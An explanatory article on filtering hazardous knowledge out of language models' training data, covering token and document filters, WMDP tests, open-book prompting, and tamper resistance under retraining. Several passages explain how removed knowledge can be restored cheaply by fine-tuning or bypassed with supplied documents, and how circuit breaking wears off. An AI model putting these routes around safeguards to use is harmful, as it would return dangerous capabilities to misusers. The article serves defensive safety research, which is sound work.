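Each step down removes more harmless tokens per extra tides token than the one before. The ratio is about 15 to 1 going from 0.9 to 0.7, 100 to 1 from 0.7 to 0.5, and 5,000 to 1 from 0.5 to 0.2. Where to stop depends on how much a model can learn from the tides text that remains, which these ratios don't measure.

Researchers often summarise a classifier with its F1 score, which combines recall (the share of the target text that it finds) with precision (the share of the flagged text that really is target text):

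F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

At a threshold of 0.5, the tides classifier has 98 percent recall but only 9 percent precision, so its F1 score is 0.16. On a test set with equal amounts of tides text and other text, the same classifier would have an F1 score of 0.98. A published F1 score is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how common the target was in the test set.

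### Filtering medicine out of a model

Rathi and Radford chose medicine as the subject to remove because they couldn't afford to train models large enough to have dangerous abilities worth measuring. They wanted to keep neighbouring subjects, especially biology. Their definition of medicine covers symptoms, treatments, human physiology and viruses, but not psychiatry, public health or pregnancy. They based it mostly on the topics in the medical exams they later used as tests, which may make the filter look slightly better than it would on a subject without such a convenient boundary.

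They labelled the tokens in four steps:

1. They took a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a language model's internal activity into separate features, each of which responds to some kind of content. Theirs had about 16,000 features and came from work on Google's Gemma 2 9B.
2. One language model wrote a description of each feature, and another judged whether the description was medical. After discarding features with unreliable descriptions, they had 600.
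3. They labelled a token as medical if at least two of those features responded to it very strongly, at four standard deviations above their average.
4. They extended the label to adjacent tokens that activated any medical feature, and repeated this until nothing changed. In this way the label can cover all of "insert the catheter" and not just "catheter".

Running this procedure on the whole training text would take too much compute, so they used it to label a sample and trained a less compute-intensive classifier on 8.2 million of the labelled tokens. The classifier uses a small language model that reads in both directions, because a word like "virus" may belong to medicine or computer security depending on the words on either side. The final version, with 224 million parameters, had an F1 score of 0.89 on web pages. Specialising helped more than size. An earlier version with 122 million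 parameters in total scored 0.88, while a general-purpose model with 395 million scored 0.81.

They then trained language models with between 61 million and 1.8 billion parameters on unfiltered text, on text without the medical documents, and on text with the medical tokens masked or removed. In a separate test at 521 million parameters, they varied the filters' threshold to remove between 3 and 50 percent of all tokens. For the same loss of medical ability, token filtering consistently reduced biology ability less than document filtering did.

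### What a 7,000-fold slowdown means

At the largest size, removing medical tokens produced what the paper calls a 7,000-fold compute slowdown. The calculation starts from the filtered model's loss, or average prediction penalty, on medical articles. Rathi and Radford then estimated how much computation an unfiltered model would need to reach the same loss:

slowdown = computation used to train the filtered model / computation an unfiltered model needs for the same medical loss

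The filtered model predicted medical text about as well as an unfiltered model trained with 1/7,000 of the computation. Document filtering had a much smaller effect, equivalent to training with about 1/30 of the computation.

These numbers are easier to understand as differences in model size. When developers divide computation efficiently between model size and training text, the computation used grows roughly with the square of the number of parameters. By that rule, token removal made the 1.8-billion-parameter model about as good at medical text as an unfiltered model with some 20 million parameters, and document filtering made it about as good as one with 330 million. The smallest model in the main experiments had 61 million parameters, so the figure of 7,000 probably comes from extending a trend line beyond the measurements, and I would treat it as a rough estimate.

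An attacker could put the knowledge back with much less computation than the 7,000-fold figure suggests, by fine-tuning the model on medical text.

The slowdown grew with model size for both kinds of filtering, which is encouraging for developers of large models, but the models tested were tiny by current standards. Rathi and Radford say the trend might reverse at some point, because a sufficiently capable model might learn a subject from the few passages the filter misses. OpenAI trained GPT-6 Astra on more than 10 trillion tokens of text. A filter with the error rates of the tides example would leave at least 200 million tokens on tides in a text of that size, or about two thousand books.

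### Exams, answers and fine-tuning

Loss on medical text is a slightly unfair measure because masking directly stops a model from practising the prediction of medical words, so the researchers also gave the largest models multiple-choice questions. On two sets of medical exam questions, the filtered models scored about as well as guessing. Token filtering slightly lowered their biology scores and had no noticeable effect on other sciences or the humanities.

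They also trained the models to chat, asked them common health questions, and used Claude Sonnet 4 to judge the answers. Token filtering made correct answers at least ten times rarer. When asked how adults get botulism, the model trained with masking gave bullying and social media as causes, and the one trained with removal described a kind of cell division. The model trained without medical documents still connected botulism with contaminated food but got the details wrong. None of them answered that it didn't know, so a filtered model may need further training before it is safe to release to the public.

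Rathi and Radford measured how much fine-tuning it took to restore the removed knowledge by training the models on medical articles until they matched the unfiltered model's loss. They compared filtering with RMU, a leading unlearning method that scrambles a finished model's internal response to a subject. At 1.8 billion parameters, undoing token removal took 13 times as many training tokens as undoing RMU. Undoing masking took 3 times as many, and undoing document filtering took 1.5 times as many. But with every method, larger models needed less fine-tuning as a share of their original training.

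Filtering also has to start early, so a developer can't save much effort by filtering only the last part of the text. When the first 40 percent of training was unfiltered, the filter became roughly ten times less effective. The same result suggests that a developer could add the medical text back late in training at a reasonable cost. The paper proposes offering that version of the model to vetted users and the filtered version to the public.

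### Working with imperfect labels

A real hazardous subject may be harder to label than medicine. To test how much labeling errors matter, Rathi and Radford flipped some of their classifier's decisions at random. The classifier already disagreed with the original labels on 11 percent of tokens. Small increases above that rate made filtering much less effective, and further increases had less and less effect.

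A lower threshold can compensate for a poor classifier. It removes nearly all of the medical text along with a lot of harmless text, but a large enough model can still learn the harmless subjects from what is left. The more aggressive filters made the models somewhat worse at everything, so a lower threshold suits developers who have text and computation to spare. It probably also works better for retaining broad subjects than for retaining a small field closely related to the excluded one, because too little text about the small field may be left to learn from.

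The labels also don't need to be very detailed. Classifiers were only slightly worse when the researchers labelled whole sentences or documents and gave each token the label of its sentence or document. In another test, a token classifier trained on a much weaker model's labels became more accurate than those labels, but a document classifier did not. This is useful for subjects without a ready-made set of features.

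Medicine was easy to filter in one respect, because it is common. In the tides example, only one token in a thousand belongs to the excluded domain, so a classifier as good as the one for medicine would have much lower precision. None of these experiments tests how well token filtering works on a subject that rare.

### Can a filtered model still learn to refuse?

Developers usually want a model to decline dangerous questions, but a model that knows nothing about a subject might not recognise dangerous questions about it. Similarly, earlier studies found that models that had seen less toxic language were worse at identifying it.

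Rathi and Radford tested this by training their chat models to refuse health questions and answer ordinary ones, then asking them new questions of both kinds. The model trained with token removal refused health questions twice as often as the unfiltered model did, without refusing noticeably more of the ordinary ones. The model trained with masking refused slightly fewer health questions than the unfiltered model. The model trained without medical documents refused ordinary questions almost as often as health questions.

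They argue that refusing only requires a model to tell familiar text from unfamiliar text. Toxic language is different because most of its words also appear in harmless contexts in the training data. A further test supports this. Small models trained with token filtering could still separate medical text from other text, but they were worse than an unfiltered model at telling neurology from infectious disease. A developer who wants a model to answer some questions within an excluded domain and refuse others would probably have trouble with a filtered model.

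### What developers have published about their filters

Anthropic's *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (Chen, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) is one of the more detailed accounts of such filtering by a large developer. It compares six ways of finding documents about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, given written rules, had the highest F1 score, 0.96, but was too expensive to run on the whole training text, so the researchers chose a much smaller model fine-tuned for the task, which scored 0.94.

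They then trained pairs of models from scratch, one on filtered text and one on unfiltered text, with the same number of documents in each. On a multiple-choice test of hazardous knowledge, filtering lowered accuracy from 33.7 to 30.8 percent. Guessing would give 25 percent, so the filter removed a third of the model's advantage over guessing:

(33.7 − 30.8) / (33.7 − 25) = 2.9 / 8.7 ≈ 33%

Filtering at the chosen threshold caused no significant loss in prose, code, mathematics, general knowledge, or ordinary chemistry and biology. But the unfiltered model was already weak on the hazardous subjects, so the experiment can't show how filtering would affect a stronger model.

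Chen and colleagues' results also show that a classifier's test score can mislead. When they added the top-scoring classifier as a second step, the combined filter stopped working, and hazardous knowledge rose slightly. They suspect that the test was unrepresentative because language models had written all of its documents, which differ from real web pages. Training a pair of models costs much more, but it directly measures how the filter affects a model's hazardous knowledge.

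According to OpenAI's model card for gpt-oss, a pair of models whose parameters it published in 2025, the company reused the filters it had built for GPT-4o, with a focus on hazardous biosecurity knowledge. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, add that OpenAI also cut several biology datasets roughly in half. They compared the larger gpt-oss model with o4-mini, an OpenAI model of similar general ability whose biology data had not been cut in this way. After training o4-mini not to refuse, they found that the two models did about equally well on biology tests, and concluded that the reduction had no substantial effect.

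This is weak evidence against filtering, because half of the data is a lot to leave in. In the tides example, halving would leave 250 million tokens, 25 times as many as the filter with 98 percent recall would leave. The result does suggest that thinning out the material on a subject achieves very little.

The 2026 documents from the largest American developers give less detail. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes the filtering in one general sentence, and the only purpose it names is reducing personal information. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026), published for European regulators, mentions safety filtering and lists keyword rules and classifiers among the possible measures against illegal content, but it doesn't name any hazardous subjects or give the amount of text removed. Anthropic's system card for Claude Fable 5, from June, mentions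 "deduplication and classification" among its filtering methods. Google's *Gemini 2.5 Deep Think Model Card* (2025) is similarly brief about its "safety filtering".

Meta says its protections start with filtering the training data, but its test results show that a lot of knowledge remains. In Meta's *Muse Spark Safety & Preparedness Report* (April 2026), Muse Spark answered 88.4 percent of the questions correctly on WMDP-Bio, a public test of knowledge related to biological hazards. GPT-5.4 scored 88.7 percent and Gemini 3.1 Pro 90.1 percent. Meta judged that Muse Spark's chemical and biological abilities probably reached its "high risk" category before safeguards. Its successor scored 89.0 percent in Meta's *Muse Spark 1.1 Evaluation Report* (2026), which withholds some details of the safeguards to avoid weakening them. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether Meta's filter had a narrow target,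 missed a lot of text, or removed material that the model could replace with knowledge from other sources.

In Fortune's *Worried AI could teach people to build bioweapons* (2025), Stella Biderman, one of the researchers behind *Deep Ignorance*, suggests competition and worries about copyright as other reasons for the secrecy. Her team could be fairly open about its filter, a keyword search followed by a classifier for suspicious documents, because its target was only a stand-in for dangerous knowledge.

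### What harm filters remove by mistake

Secrecy about filters makes their side effects harder to study. Stranisci and Hardmeier surveyed 55 technical reports on language models and found that recent reports tend to disclose less about filtering than those from a few years earlier. They found no mention of a strategy for filtering out harmful content for ten models or model families, including GPT-4, Claude and DeepSeek-V3.

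They then ran seven filters themselves on samples of web pages from 2024. Most of these filters look for offensive language rather than hazardous knowledge, but they use the same basic methods. Each sample had about 103,000 documents, in which the researchers identified some 128,000 mentions of real people with entries in Wikidata, a public database. They sorted the people by gender and by Western or "post-colonial" origin, a category that includes minorities such as African Americans. The table shows the share of mentions that each filter removed.

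| Filter | Western men | Western women | Post-colonial men | Post-colonial women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shutterstock's list of offensive words | 2.3% | 4.2% | 1.6% | 3.0% |
| Hatebase word list | 0.4% | 0.5% | 0.6% | 0.9% |
| Perspective toxicity classifier | 0.11% | 0.13% | 0.11% | 0.11% |
| FastText hate-speech classifier | 0.3% | 0.9% | 0.3% | 0.7% |
| profanity-check classifier | 0.21% | 0.89% | 0.22% | 0.52% |
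| Similarity to Wikipedia | 15.1% | 12.7% | 17.2% | 11.2% |
| Similarity to pages popular on Reddit | 44.6% | 33.1% | 42.6% | 33.4% |

Stranisci and Hardmeier's conclusion that filtering affects women most is true of the filters for offensive language. Profanity-check, for example, removed mentions of Western women four times as often as mentions of Western men. But the two quality filters, which keep text that resembles an approved collection, removed more mentions of men and far more text overall. The removal rates also include sentences that deserved removal, so some of the difference between men and women may exist because people write more abuse and pornography about women, rather than because the filters misjudge harmless sentences.

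Even so, the table shows how a small average error can fall unevenly. A filter for hazardous knowledge is likely to do most of its accidental damage in neighbouring sciences. When Chen and colleagues set their threshold too aggressively, they lost mainly ordinary chemistry and biology. A developer can look for such damage before training by sampling the flagged text, sorting it by subject and by the people it mentions, and counting how much of each group the filter would wrongly remove.

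## Checking whether a filtered model lacks the knowledge

A developer can check whether filtering worked by quizzing the model on the excluded domain, but a low score can be misleading. The quiz may be badly designed, and a model that fails from memory may do well with a textbook in its prompt or after a little more training. *Deep Ignorance*, by Kyle O'Brien, Stephen Casper and colleagues, examined all of these possibilities. The team, from EleutherAI (a non-profit research group), the UK's AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford, trained several models from scratch that differed only in how their training text was filtered. They also published the models, which has let other researchers test them.

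### The filter and the models

The team needed to exclude a harmless domain that resembles dangerous knowledge, so they chose the biology part of the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP) benchmark, which has 1,273 multiple-choice questions on background knowledge related to biological threats. The benchmark comes with 24,453 research papers on the same subjects and 66,360 on general biology, which gave the team labelled examples of what to remove and what to keep.

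Their filter has two stages:

1. A list of blocked terms. Llama 3.3 70B, a language model from Meta, picked out scientific terms from 15,231 of the papers on the excluded domain. The team dropped terms that are also common in general biology, which left 6,178. A simple text search looks for these terms in every document. About 91 percent of documents contain fewer than two of them, and the filter keeps those without looking further.
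2. A classifier. A small language model called ModernBERT-Large scores each of the other documents, and the filter removes a document if any part of it scores above the threshold.

Searching for words takes very little computation, and the classifier only has to process about one document in eleven. Building the whole pipeline and running it on all the text took less than 1 percent of the computation used to train one model.

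Research papers look different from most web pages, so a classifier trained only on papers might miss the same knowledge in another form. The team therefore had a language model rewrite papers as lectures, exams and articles, and added about 75,000 real web documents that Llama had labelled.

Each model has 6.9 billion parameters and trained on 550 billion tokens. The first 500 billion came from web pages, and the last 50 billion from a mixture with many more scientific papers and practice questions. The main comparison is between an unfiltered model and two filtered ones. The strong filter removes every document with two or more blocked terms, without using the classifier. It removed 8.4 percent of the web documents and 9.4 percent of the final mixture. The weak filter does the same to the web documents but uses the classifier on the final mixture, and removed 5.0 percent of it. Both filtered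 models trained on a little of their remaining text more than once, so that all three models trained on the same number of tokens.

Most of what the strong filter removed was probably harmless. On a varied test set, the list of terms caught 98 percent of the documents in the excluded domain, but 56 percent of the documents it flagged were about something else. The share of wrongly flagged documents must be higher on the web, where the excluded domain is much rarer. When the team used both stages on the web documents with a less cautious threshold, the filter removed only 0.9 percent of them.

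### Answering from memory

A closed-book test supplies no documents, so the model has to answer from what it has learned. WMDP gives four options per question, so a model that guesses at random should score 25 percent.

A model can beat that score without knowing anything if the options give the answer away. For example, a test on tides might ask why most coasts have two high tides a day and offer these options:

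- A. The wind
- B. Melting ice
- C. The moon pulls harder on the near side of the Earth than on its centre, and harder on the centre than on the far side
- D. The heat of the sun

Someone who has never heard of tides would probably choose C, because it is the longest and most careful answer. WMDP has the same weakness. O'Brien and colleagues found that always choosing the longest answer scores 46 percent on it.

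Three other language models, also given the options without the questions, scored between 50 and 55 percent. All three chose the right option for the same 405 questions. If their successes had been unrelated, all three would have been right on only about 180 questions, so they were apparently using many of the same clues.

The team corrected for this in two ways. They dropped the 405 questions, which left 868. They also made a version with hidden options, known as a cloze test, in which the model never compares the answers side by side. The researchers calculate how probable the model finds each answer as a continuation of the question:

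score of an answer = (log *p*₁ + log *p*₂ + … + log *p*ₙ) / *n*

Here *p*₁ to *p*ₙ are the probabilities that the model assigns, in order, to the answer's *n* tokens. The answer with the highest score counts as the model's choice. Dividing by *n* keeps long answers from scoring lower just because they have more tokens. The team left out 197 questions that don't work without visible options, such as those with "all of the above" as an answer.

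| Questions | Unfiltered | Weak filter | Strong filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 1,273 | 52.8% | 41.2% | 39.9% |
| The 405 guessable ones | 73.3% | 56.8% | 49.1% |
| The other 868 | 43.2% | 33.9% | 34.7% |
| 1,076 with hidden options | 36.3% | 26.8% | 24.4% |

On the full set, both filtered models scored lower than they would have by always picking the longest answer. How well the filter seems to work depends heavily on the test version. The weak filter removed 42 percent of the unfiltered model's lead over random guessing on the full set, 51 percent on the 868 questions, and 84 percent when the answer options were hidden.

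In its summary of *Deep Ignorance* for general readers, EleutherAI writes that the best filters brought WMDP scores close to random chance. This is true when the models aren't shown the answer options. On the 868 questions, though, the filtered models still scored about 9 points above chance, which is too large a gap to be luck. They may have used ordinary biology to rule out some options, or learned something from documents that the filter missed, and a closed-book score can't be used to distinguish between these explanations.

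The guessable questions also seem to measure some real knowledge. Filtering lowered scores on them by 17 to 24 points, compared with about 9 points on the rest. The larger drop would be odd if the only clues were length and wording. A model that knows the subject can sometimes tell that only one option is true, whatever the question was.

A failed experiment gives another reason to distrust small differences in these scores. The team had Claude 3.7 Sonnet rewrite the WMDP papers with wrong facts and added them to the training text, hoping to make the filtered models harder to retrain. This often raised the models' scores. The researchers suspect that the biological language helped the models exploit clues in the questions. Some true facts may also have survived, since one set of instructions was to preserve common knowledge.

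A test that hides the answer options can understate a model's knowledge. Llama 3.1 8B, a stronger model of similar size, scored 72 percent on the full set but only 46 percent with hidden options. A model may have learned a fact and still assign a higher probability to a wrong answer with more ordinary wording. An evaluation of a filter should therefore use both formats and include an unfiltered model for comparison.

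The team also considered whether the filter had removed exam-style text and so made the models worse at multiple-choice questions in general. They trained the unfiltered model and the weakly filtered model further on nearly 99,000 multiple-choice documents, after removing any with blocked terms. Both models gained about 2 points on the 868 questions, so the gap between them stayed almost the same.

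### Checking what the filter should have left alone

A filter also has to leave the retained domain intact. The team used four common tests for this.

| Test | What it measures | Unfiltered | Weak filter | Strong filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | Exam questions in 57 subjects | 44.9% | 44.8% | 43.2% |
| PIQA | Common sense about physical objects | 76.4% | 76.9% | 75.7% |
| LAMBADA | Predicting the last word of a passage | 47.1% | 54.1% | 47.3% |
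| HellaSwag | Choosing a sensible continuation | 55.8% | 55.8% | 55.9% |

The weak filter seems to have hardly reduced performance, and the strong one slightly lowered the MMLU score. There was only one training run for each filter, so the 7-point rise on LAMBADA may be chance and is probably not a benefit of filtering.

These averages can hide damage to related subjects. Only four of MMLU's 57 subjects are close to the excluded domain, so a loss of 10 points in all four would lower the average by about 0.7 points. The team looked at high-school and college biology separately and judged the effects on general abilities to be minor. A developer who filters another subject should also check the most closely related subjects separately.

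Removing almost a tenth of the training documents did the models little harm, so the researchers concluded that removing too little is a more common problem than removing too much. That may depend on how much spare text is available. These researchers had a very large web collection to draw from and could replace what they removed.

The main weakness of the closed-book results is that the unfiltered model also had limited knowledge. To save money for more experiments, the team stopped training it once it passed 50 percent on WMDP, while the leading models in Meta's tests scored around 90 percent. The results show that a cheap filter can keep a small model from learning most of the facts in a broad subject, but not that it would do the same for a larger model. WMDP also tests only factual knowledge, while real misuse may require other abilities, such as using software tools.

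### Answering with the text supplied

An open-book test puts a document containing the answer into the prompt. O'Brien and colleagues took 1,000 abstracts from the WMDP papers and had Claude 3.7 Sonnet write a multiple-choice question about each. They asked for questions that experts could answer from memory but other people would find hard without the abstract and trivial with it. They then tested the models with and without the abstracts.

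The filtered models scored close to random chance on this test, but they scored almost as well as the unfiltered model when given the abstracts.

This isn't surprising, because finding a statement in a passage is a skill models learn from text on every subject. If the prompt states that the highest tides come shortly after a new or full moon, a model that has never read about tides can still answer a question about when the highest tides come. The filtered models did slightly worse than the unfiltered one, perhaps because knowing something about a subject helps when reading about it.

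This open-book test was about as easy as such a test can be, because the model already had the right abstract, with nothing misleading or contradictory beside it. A user with a practical aim would often need the model to find suitable documents and combine several of them. Human experts are better than novices at finding answers on the web, and models that know a subject may have the same advantage over models that don't. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) write in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* that they know of no direct test of this in large models. Supplied text may also be little help to a model that, like LittleLearner, lacks skills as well as facts.

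One defence, circuit breaking, did stop models from using the abstracts. It is extra training, applied to a finished model, that disrupts the model's internal activity when an unwanted subject comes up. It combined well with filtering, but no defence the team tried worked against retraining and supplied text together.

The open-book result can be useful to a company that keeps its model on its own servers, because the company could give vetted users a library on the excluded domain and withhold it from everyone else. No one can enforce that restriction once a model's parameters are public.

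In 2025 the researchers played down the danger of giving a model search tools, arguing that a person could use the same tools without a model. One of the paper's lead authors has since called this a failure to think ahead. The author can program, but by autumn 2026 was getting much more done with AI agents. In the same way, a model could help someone who is able to read the relevant papers but would take much longer to apply them alone.

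### Retraining the model

Fine-tuning on unrelated text can help distinguish a model that lacks knowledge from one in which it is only suppressed. The text shouldn't teach the model the excluded subject, so if its scores on that subject jump, the knowledge was probably already there. When O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned models on ordinary encyclopedia articles, the filtered models' WMDP scores didn't improve, while the protection provided by circuit breaking quickly wore off.

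They then fine-tuned the models on the WMDP papers. The filtered models improved but still scored noticeably below the unfiltered model after 10,000 parameter updates on about 300 million tokens. Models with only circuit breaking returned to the unfiltered level after a small fraction of that training. According to the paper, filtering withstood more than ten times as much retraining as earlier safeguards that developers add to finished models.

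The researchers call the filtered models tamper-resistant, meaning that their scores stayed below those of the unfiltered model. They don't expect a filter to withstand unlimited training on good text. The scores did rise, so a University of Oxford press release (2025) overstates the result in saying that the model "had no basis for acquiring dangerous capabilities, even after further training attempts". The 300 million tokens were also only about 0.06 percent of what the model had already trained on. The researchers say that this is not very much, and that anyone able to do a little retraining could easily do more.

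The computing needed for retraining is cheap. Casper and colleagues estimate that even thousands of steps may cost only tens of dollars. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues, 2026) puts the cost for its largest protein model at about 80 dollars. Both figures assume that whoever does the retraining already has suitable text.

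It is uncertain how much protection this assumption gives. *Deep Ignorance* argued that obtaining the text could become the main obstacle, because the WMDP datasets and questions cost more than $200,000 to make. That sum also covered the questions, so it is a poor guide to the cost of the text alone. On the other hand, the WMDP papers are fairly harmless, and assembling hazardous material may take much more expertise. By 2026 Casper and O'Brien were more cautious, writing with their colleagues that it was unclear whether obtaining the text is a meaningful obstacle.

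### Later tests and second thoughts

The most direct challenge to the retraining result is *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (Rosati, Carbo and colleagues, 2026), which retested the published models and found that the filtered model's advantage can vanish or reverse. The paper describes the original result as simply an artifact, but that goes beyond its evidence, because its runs had fewer than 300 steps and can't show what would happen over 10,000.

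Their more general argument is harder to dismiss. They argue that how little a model knows about a subject doesn't determine how quickly it can learn it. If this is right, a developer can't infer from a low closed-book score that recovering the knowledge would take a lot of retraining, and slow retraining is only moderate evidence that a model started out ignorant. The amount of retraining needed can also change with the filter already in place, since Glarou and Jaggi raised it more than twentyfold over filtering alone in an experiment with medical text.

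The UK's AI Security Institute, which took part in the original study, has also become more guarded. Its *Pretraining data filtering in open-weight biological models* (2026) calls filtering effective and selective but not necessarily durable. The lead author who reconsidered the argument about search tools also worries that the 2025 paper made filtering look too good. The author thinks the paper should have said more clearly that filtering is not enough to protect a model with public parameters, and that companies may now be relying on it too much.

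The good closed-book results don't carry over to everything a developer might want to exclude. *Deep Ignorance* also tested two smaller models from other researchers, one of which had been trained on text without toxic and harmful material. The filtered model was only slightly harder to retrain into complying with harmful requests, and examples of compliance in the prompt affected it more than they affected the unfiltered model. The paper's hypothesis is that filtering works on precise facts, which come from a small share of the documents, but not on general habits such as rudeness or willingness to help, which a model can pick up from almost any text.

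Even for factual knowledge, the evidence is mixed. Casper and colleagues conclude that filtering out a whole scientific field builds more durable safeguards than filtering out a niche topic. They also suggest that details of the filter may explain why OpenAI had so little success filtering gpt-oss's training data.

### Not knowing a fact and not being able to work it out

None of these tests shows whether a filtered model could work out a missing fact if it had time to reason. In the hidden-options test, for example, the researchers only compared the probabilities the models assigned to four ready-made answers, without having the models write anything.

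Suppose a question asks how much time passes between one high tide and the next. A model that has never read about tides may assign "12 hours 25 minutes" no higher probability than the other answers. If it could write a few pages before answering, it might reason that the moon returns to the same place in the sky every 24 hours 50 minutes and that its pull raises the water on opposite sides of the Earth, so high tides should come every 12 hours 25 minutes. The model could therefore fail the closed-book test and still be able to give a user the right answer.

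A closed-book test of this kind covers only the part of a model's inference closure that the model can recall or infer almost immediately. The open-book test doesn't measure the rest, because the passage already contains the answer. Retraining doesn't either, since the new text may state the missing fact.

When the team announced the paper online in 2025, one reader asked whether they had tried indirect questions, which describe a desired effect without naming the excluded subject. The reader thought current models might be too weak to reconstruct much this way, but more capable ones might succeed. Casper and colleagues list a similar open problem for the field, which is whether dangerous abilities can emerge from harmless documents that a filter has rightly kept.

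The published models aren't well suited to testing whether a model can infer the excluded knowledge. They are small, and the team did not fine-tune them into assistants. If one of them failed to derive the timing of the tides, that would be weak evidence that a much better reasoner trained on the same text would also fail. Testing a better reasoner would require training one without the excluded material, and even the small models in this study were produced under a computing contract worth $476,000.

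## Measuring how much ability related material supplies

A developer needs a comparison model to measure transfer, which is the ability that related text supplies. If the filtered model answers 39 percent of tide questions correctly, that score is hard to interpret without the score of a model trained with the tides text.

### Matched models at several sizes

The two models should have the same design, parameter count and number of training tokens, so that only the excluded domain differs. The developer tests both on the excluded domain and on the retained domain, then repeats the comparison at several model sizes, because a filter that works on a small model could fail on a large one.

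Suppose a small filtered model and a small unfiltered model both score 30 percent on tides. At a larger size, the unfiltered model scores 55 percent and the filtered one 39. The filtered model has then gained this share of the improvement that size brought the unfiltered one:

(39 − 30) / (55 − 30) = 9 / 25 = 36%

The larger filtered model's score is 71 percent of the unfiltered model's (39 / 55). If the test has four options per question, and we subtract the 25 points that guessing would earn from both scores, it is 47 percent (14 / 30). So the 64 percent figure is not the share of the model's ability that the filter removed. The share of the gain is most useful for measures without a natural zero, such as the average prediction penalty, and it depends on which small model the developer starts from.

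Training time is another way to express the result. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) defines a compute ratio, the fraction of the unfiltered model's training after which it predicted a subject as well as the finished filtered model does. A ratio of 1 means that filtering did not worsen the model's predictions on the subject, and 0 means that the filtered model predicts it no better than an untrained one.

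They tried this on two million synthetic children's stories, sorted into 48 topics. A small model that had read no stories about deadlines had a compute ratio of 0.65 on them. Stories about deadlines share most of their vocabulary and plot with other stories, so we should expect a lot of transfer. Rathi and Radford's estimate of a 7,000-fold slowdown for medicine is a similar measure, but it compares models of different sizes rather than stages of one training run.

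None of these measures separates transfer from leakage. A developer can check for leakage by tightening the filter and training again. If the tides score drops, some of the original score came from text the first filter let through.

### Protein models that never saw a virus

Maiwald and colleagues made an unusually thorough version of this comparison, using proteins instead of prose. A protein is a chain of amino acids, which biologists write as a string of letters. A protein language model trains on these strings much as a chatbot's model trains on sentences, except that it learns to predict hidden letters from the letters on both sides.

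The researchers trained models at five sizes, from 8 million to 3 billion parameters, each on about 315 billion tokens. The models followed the design of ESM-2, a widely used family of protein models. The full collection had 49.5 million sequences, and each filter removed everything that the narrower ones did.

| What the filter removed | Share of all sequences |
|---|---|
| Proteins from families of viruses that infect humans | 0.11% |
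| Proteins from families of viruses that infect any animal, plant or other organism with complex cells | 0.26% |
| All viral proteins | 0.88% |
| All viral proteins and similar proteins from other organisms | 4.8% |

At 3 billion parameters, they trained only an unfiltered model and models with the two widest filters. They also removed training sequences that closely matched test sequences, so that no model could do well by memorising answers.

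One test measured the penalty for failing to predict hidden letters. Another measured how well a model could predict the effects of mutations, using a rank correlation that is 1 if the model ranks the mutations in the same order as laboratory measurements and 0 if the two orders are unrelated. The table shows how removing all viral proteins changed the results on viral proteins, and how much further the penalty rose when the filter also removed similar proteins.

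| Parameters | Rise in penalty | Change in mutation score | Further rise in penalty without similar proteins |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 million | 0.006 | +0.001 | 0.0005 |
| 35 million | 0.019 | −0.002 | 0.0007 |
| 150 million | 0.074 | −0.019 | 0.012 |
| 650 million | 0.125 | −0.068 | 0.036 |
| 3 billion | 0.173 | −0.124 | 0.086 |

A rise of 0.173 means the model typically gave the correct letter a probability about 16 percent lower. For the smallest model, the difference was less than 1 percent. The changes in mutation score were statistically significant only for the two largest models. On non-viral proteins, the penalty changed by no more than 0.008 at any model size.

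A third test, in which models predicted which distant parts of a protein touch when it folds, gave a similar result. From 150 million parameters upwards, filtered models were less accurate than unfiltered ones on viral proteins, and the gap grew with model size. On non-viral proteins, the largest filtered model was slightly more accurate than its unfiltered counterpart.

The larger filtered models were still better at viral proteins than the smaller ones, but the unfiltered models improved more with size, so the gap between them widened. The gap also grew during training. For the 650-million-parameter model with the widest filter, it rose from 0.058 after 25,000 steps to 0.147 after 150,000, when training stopped. The original ESM-2 models trained for 500,000 steps, so the experiment may understate the effect of filtering on a fully trained model.

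### What the 36 percent describes

Increasing model size from 8 million to 3 billion parameters raised the mutation score on viral proteins by 0.196 for unfiltered models and by 0.071, or 36 percent as much, for filtered models, which were trained without viral proteins. On non-viral proteins, both kinds of model gained about 0.23, and the filtered models' gain was 99 percent as large as the unfiltered models'.

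As in the tides example, 36 percent is a share of the improvement from scale, and the share of total ability that survived is larger. In a related test at 3 billion parameters, the model with the widest filter scored 0.141 on viral proteins. The paper's figures imply a score of about 0.26 for the unfiltered model, so the filtered model scored a little over half as much.

The 36 percent estimate has a wide 95 percent confidence interval, from 13 to 60 percent, because the researchers had only 31 sets of measurements on viral proteins. For other proteins they had 186, and the interval is 96 to 103 percent. They trained each model only once, so they couldn't measure how much the results vary between training runs. The experiment shows fairly clearly that viral ability grew more slowly without viral data, but it is much less clear whether related proteins supplied an eighth of the gain or more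 than half.

Some of the ability that related proteins supplied came from very close relatives. The widest filter removed an extra 1.9 million non-viral sequences that resemble viral ones. This hardly affected the small models, but at 3 billion parameters it made the rise in penalty 50% larger. The largest model had evidently learned something about viruses from those sequences that the smallest had not, which is to be expected if a stronger learner has a larger inference closure.

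Whether to call this leakage or transfer depends on where the developer draws the boundary of the excluded domain. A page about tidal bores, the waves that a rising tide sends up some rivers, presents the same problem because it belongs under rivers but would teach a model a good deal about tides. A developer who has the budget to train two filtered models can include such pages in the training data for only one of them, then compare the two to see how much the pages matter.

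Later training can also increase transfer from related material. When Maiwald and colleagues fine-tuned the most heavily filtered 3-billion-parameter model on measurements of non-viral proteins only, its viral score rose from 0.141 to 0.214. The unfiltered model also improved with this fine-tuning and still scored 0.091 higher. A score measured right after pretraining can therefore understate what a filtered model can do once it has learned the task from permitted examples.

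### One family accounts for most of the loss

The effect was very uneven across viral families, which the averages do not show. In the 3-billion-parameter model trained without viral proteins, the retroviruses alone accounted for about 78 percent of the total rise in penalty among families with enough test sequences to judge. They supplied 6 of the 31 sets of mutation measurements but accounted for just over half of the total loss in mutation score. They were also the only family for which the researchers could be confident that the score had fallen.

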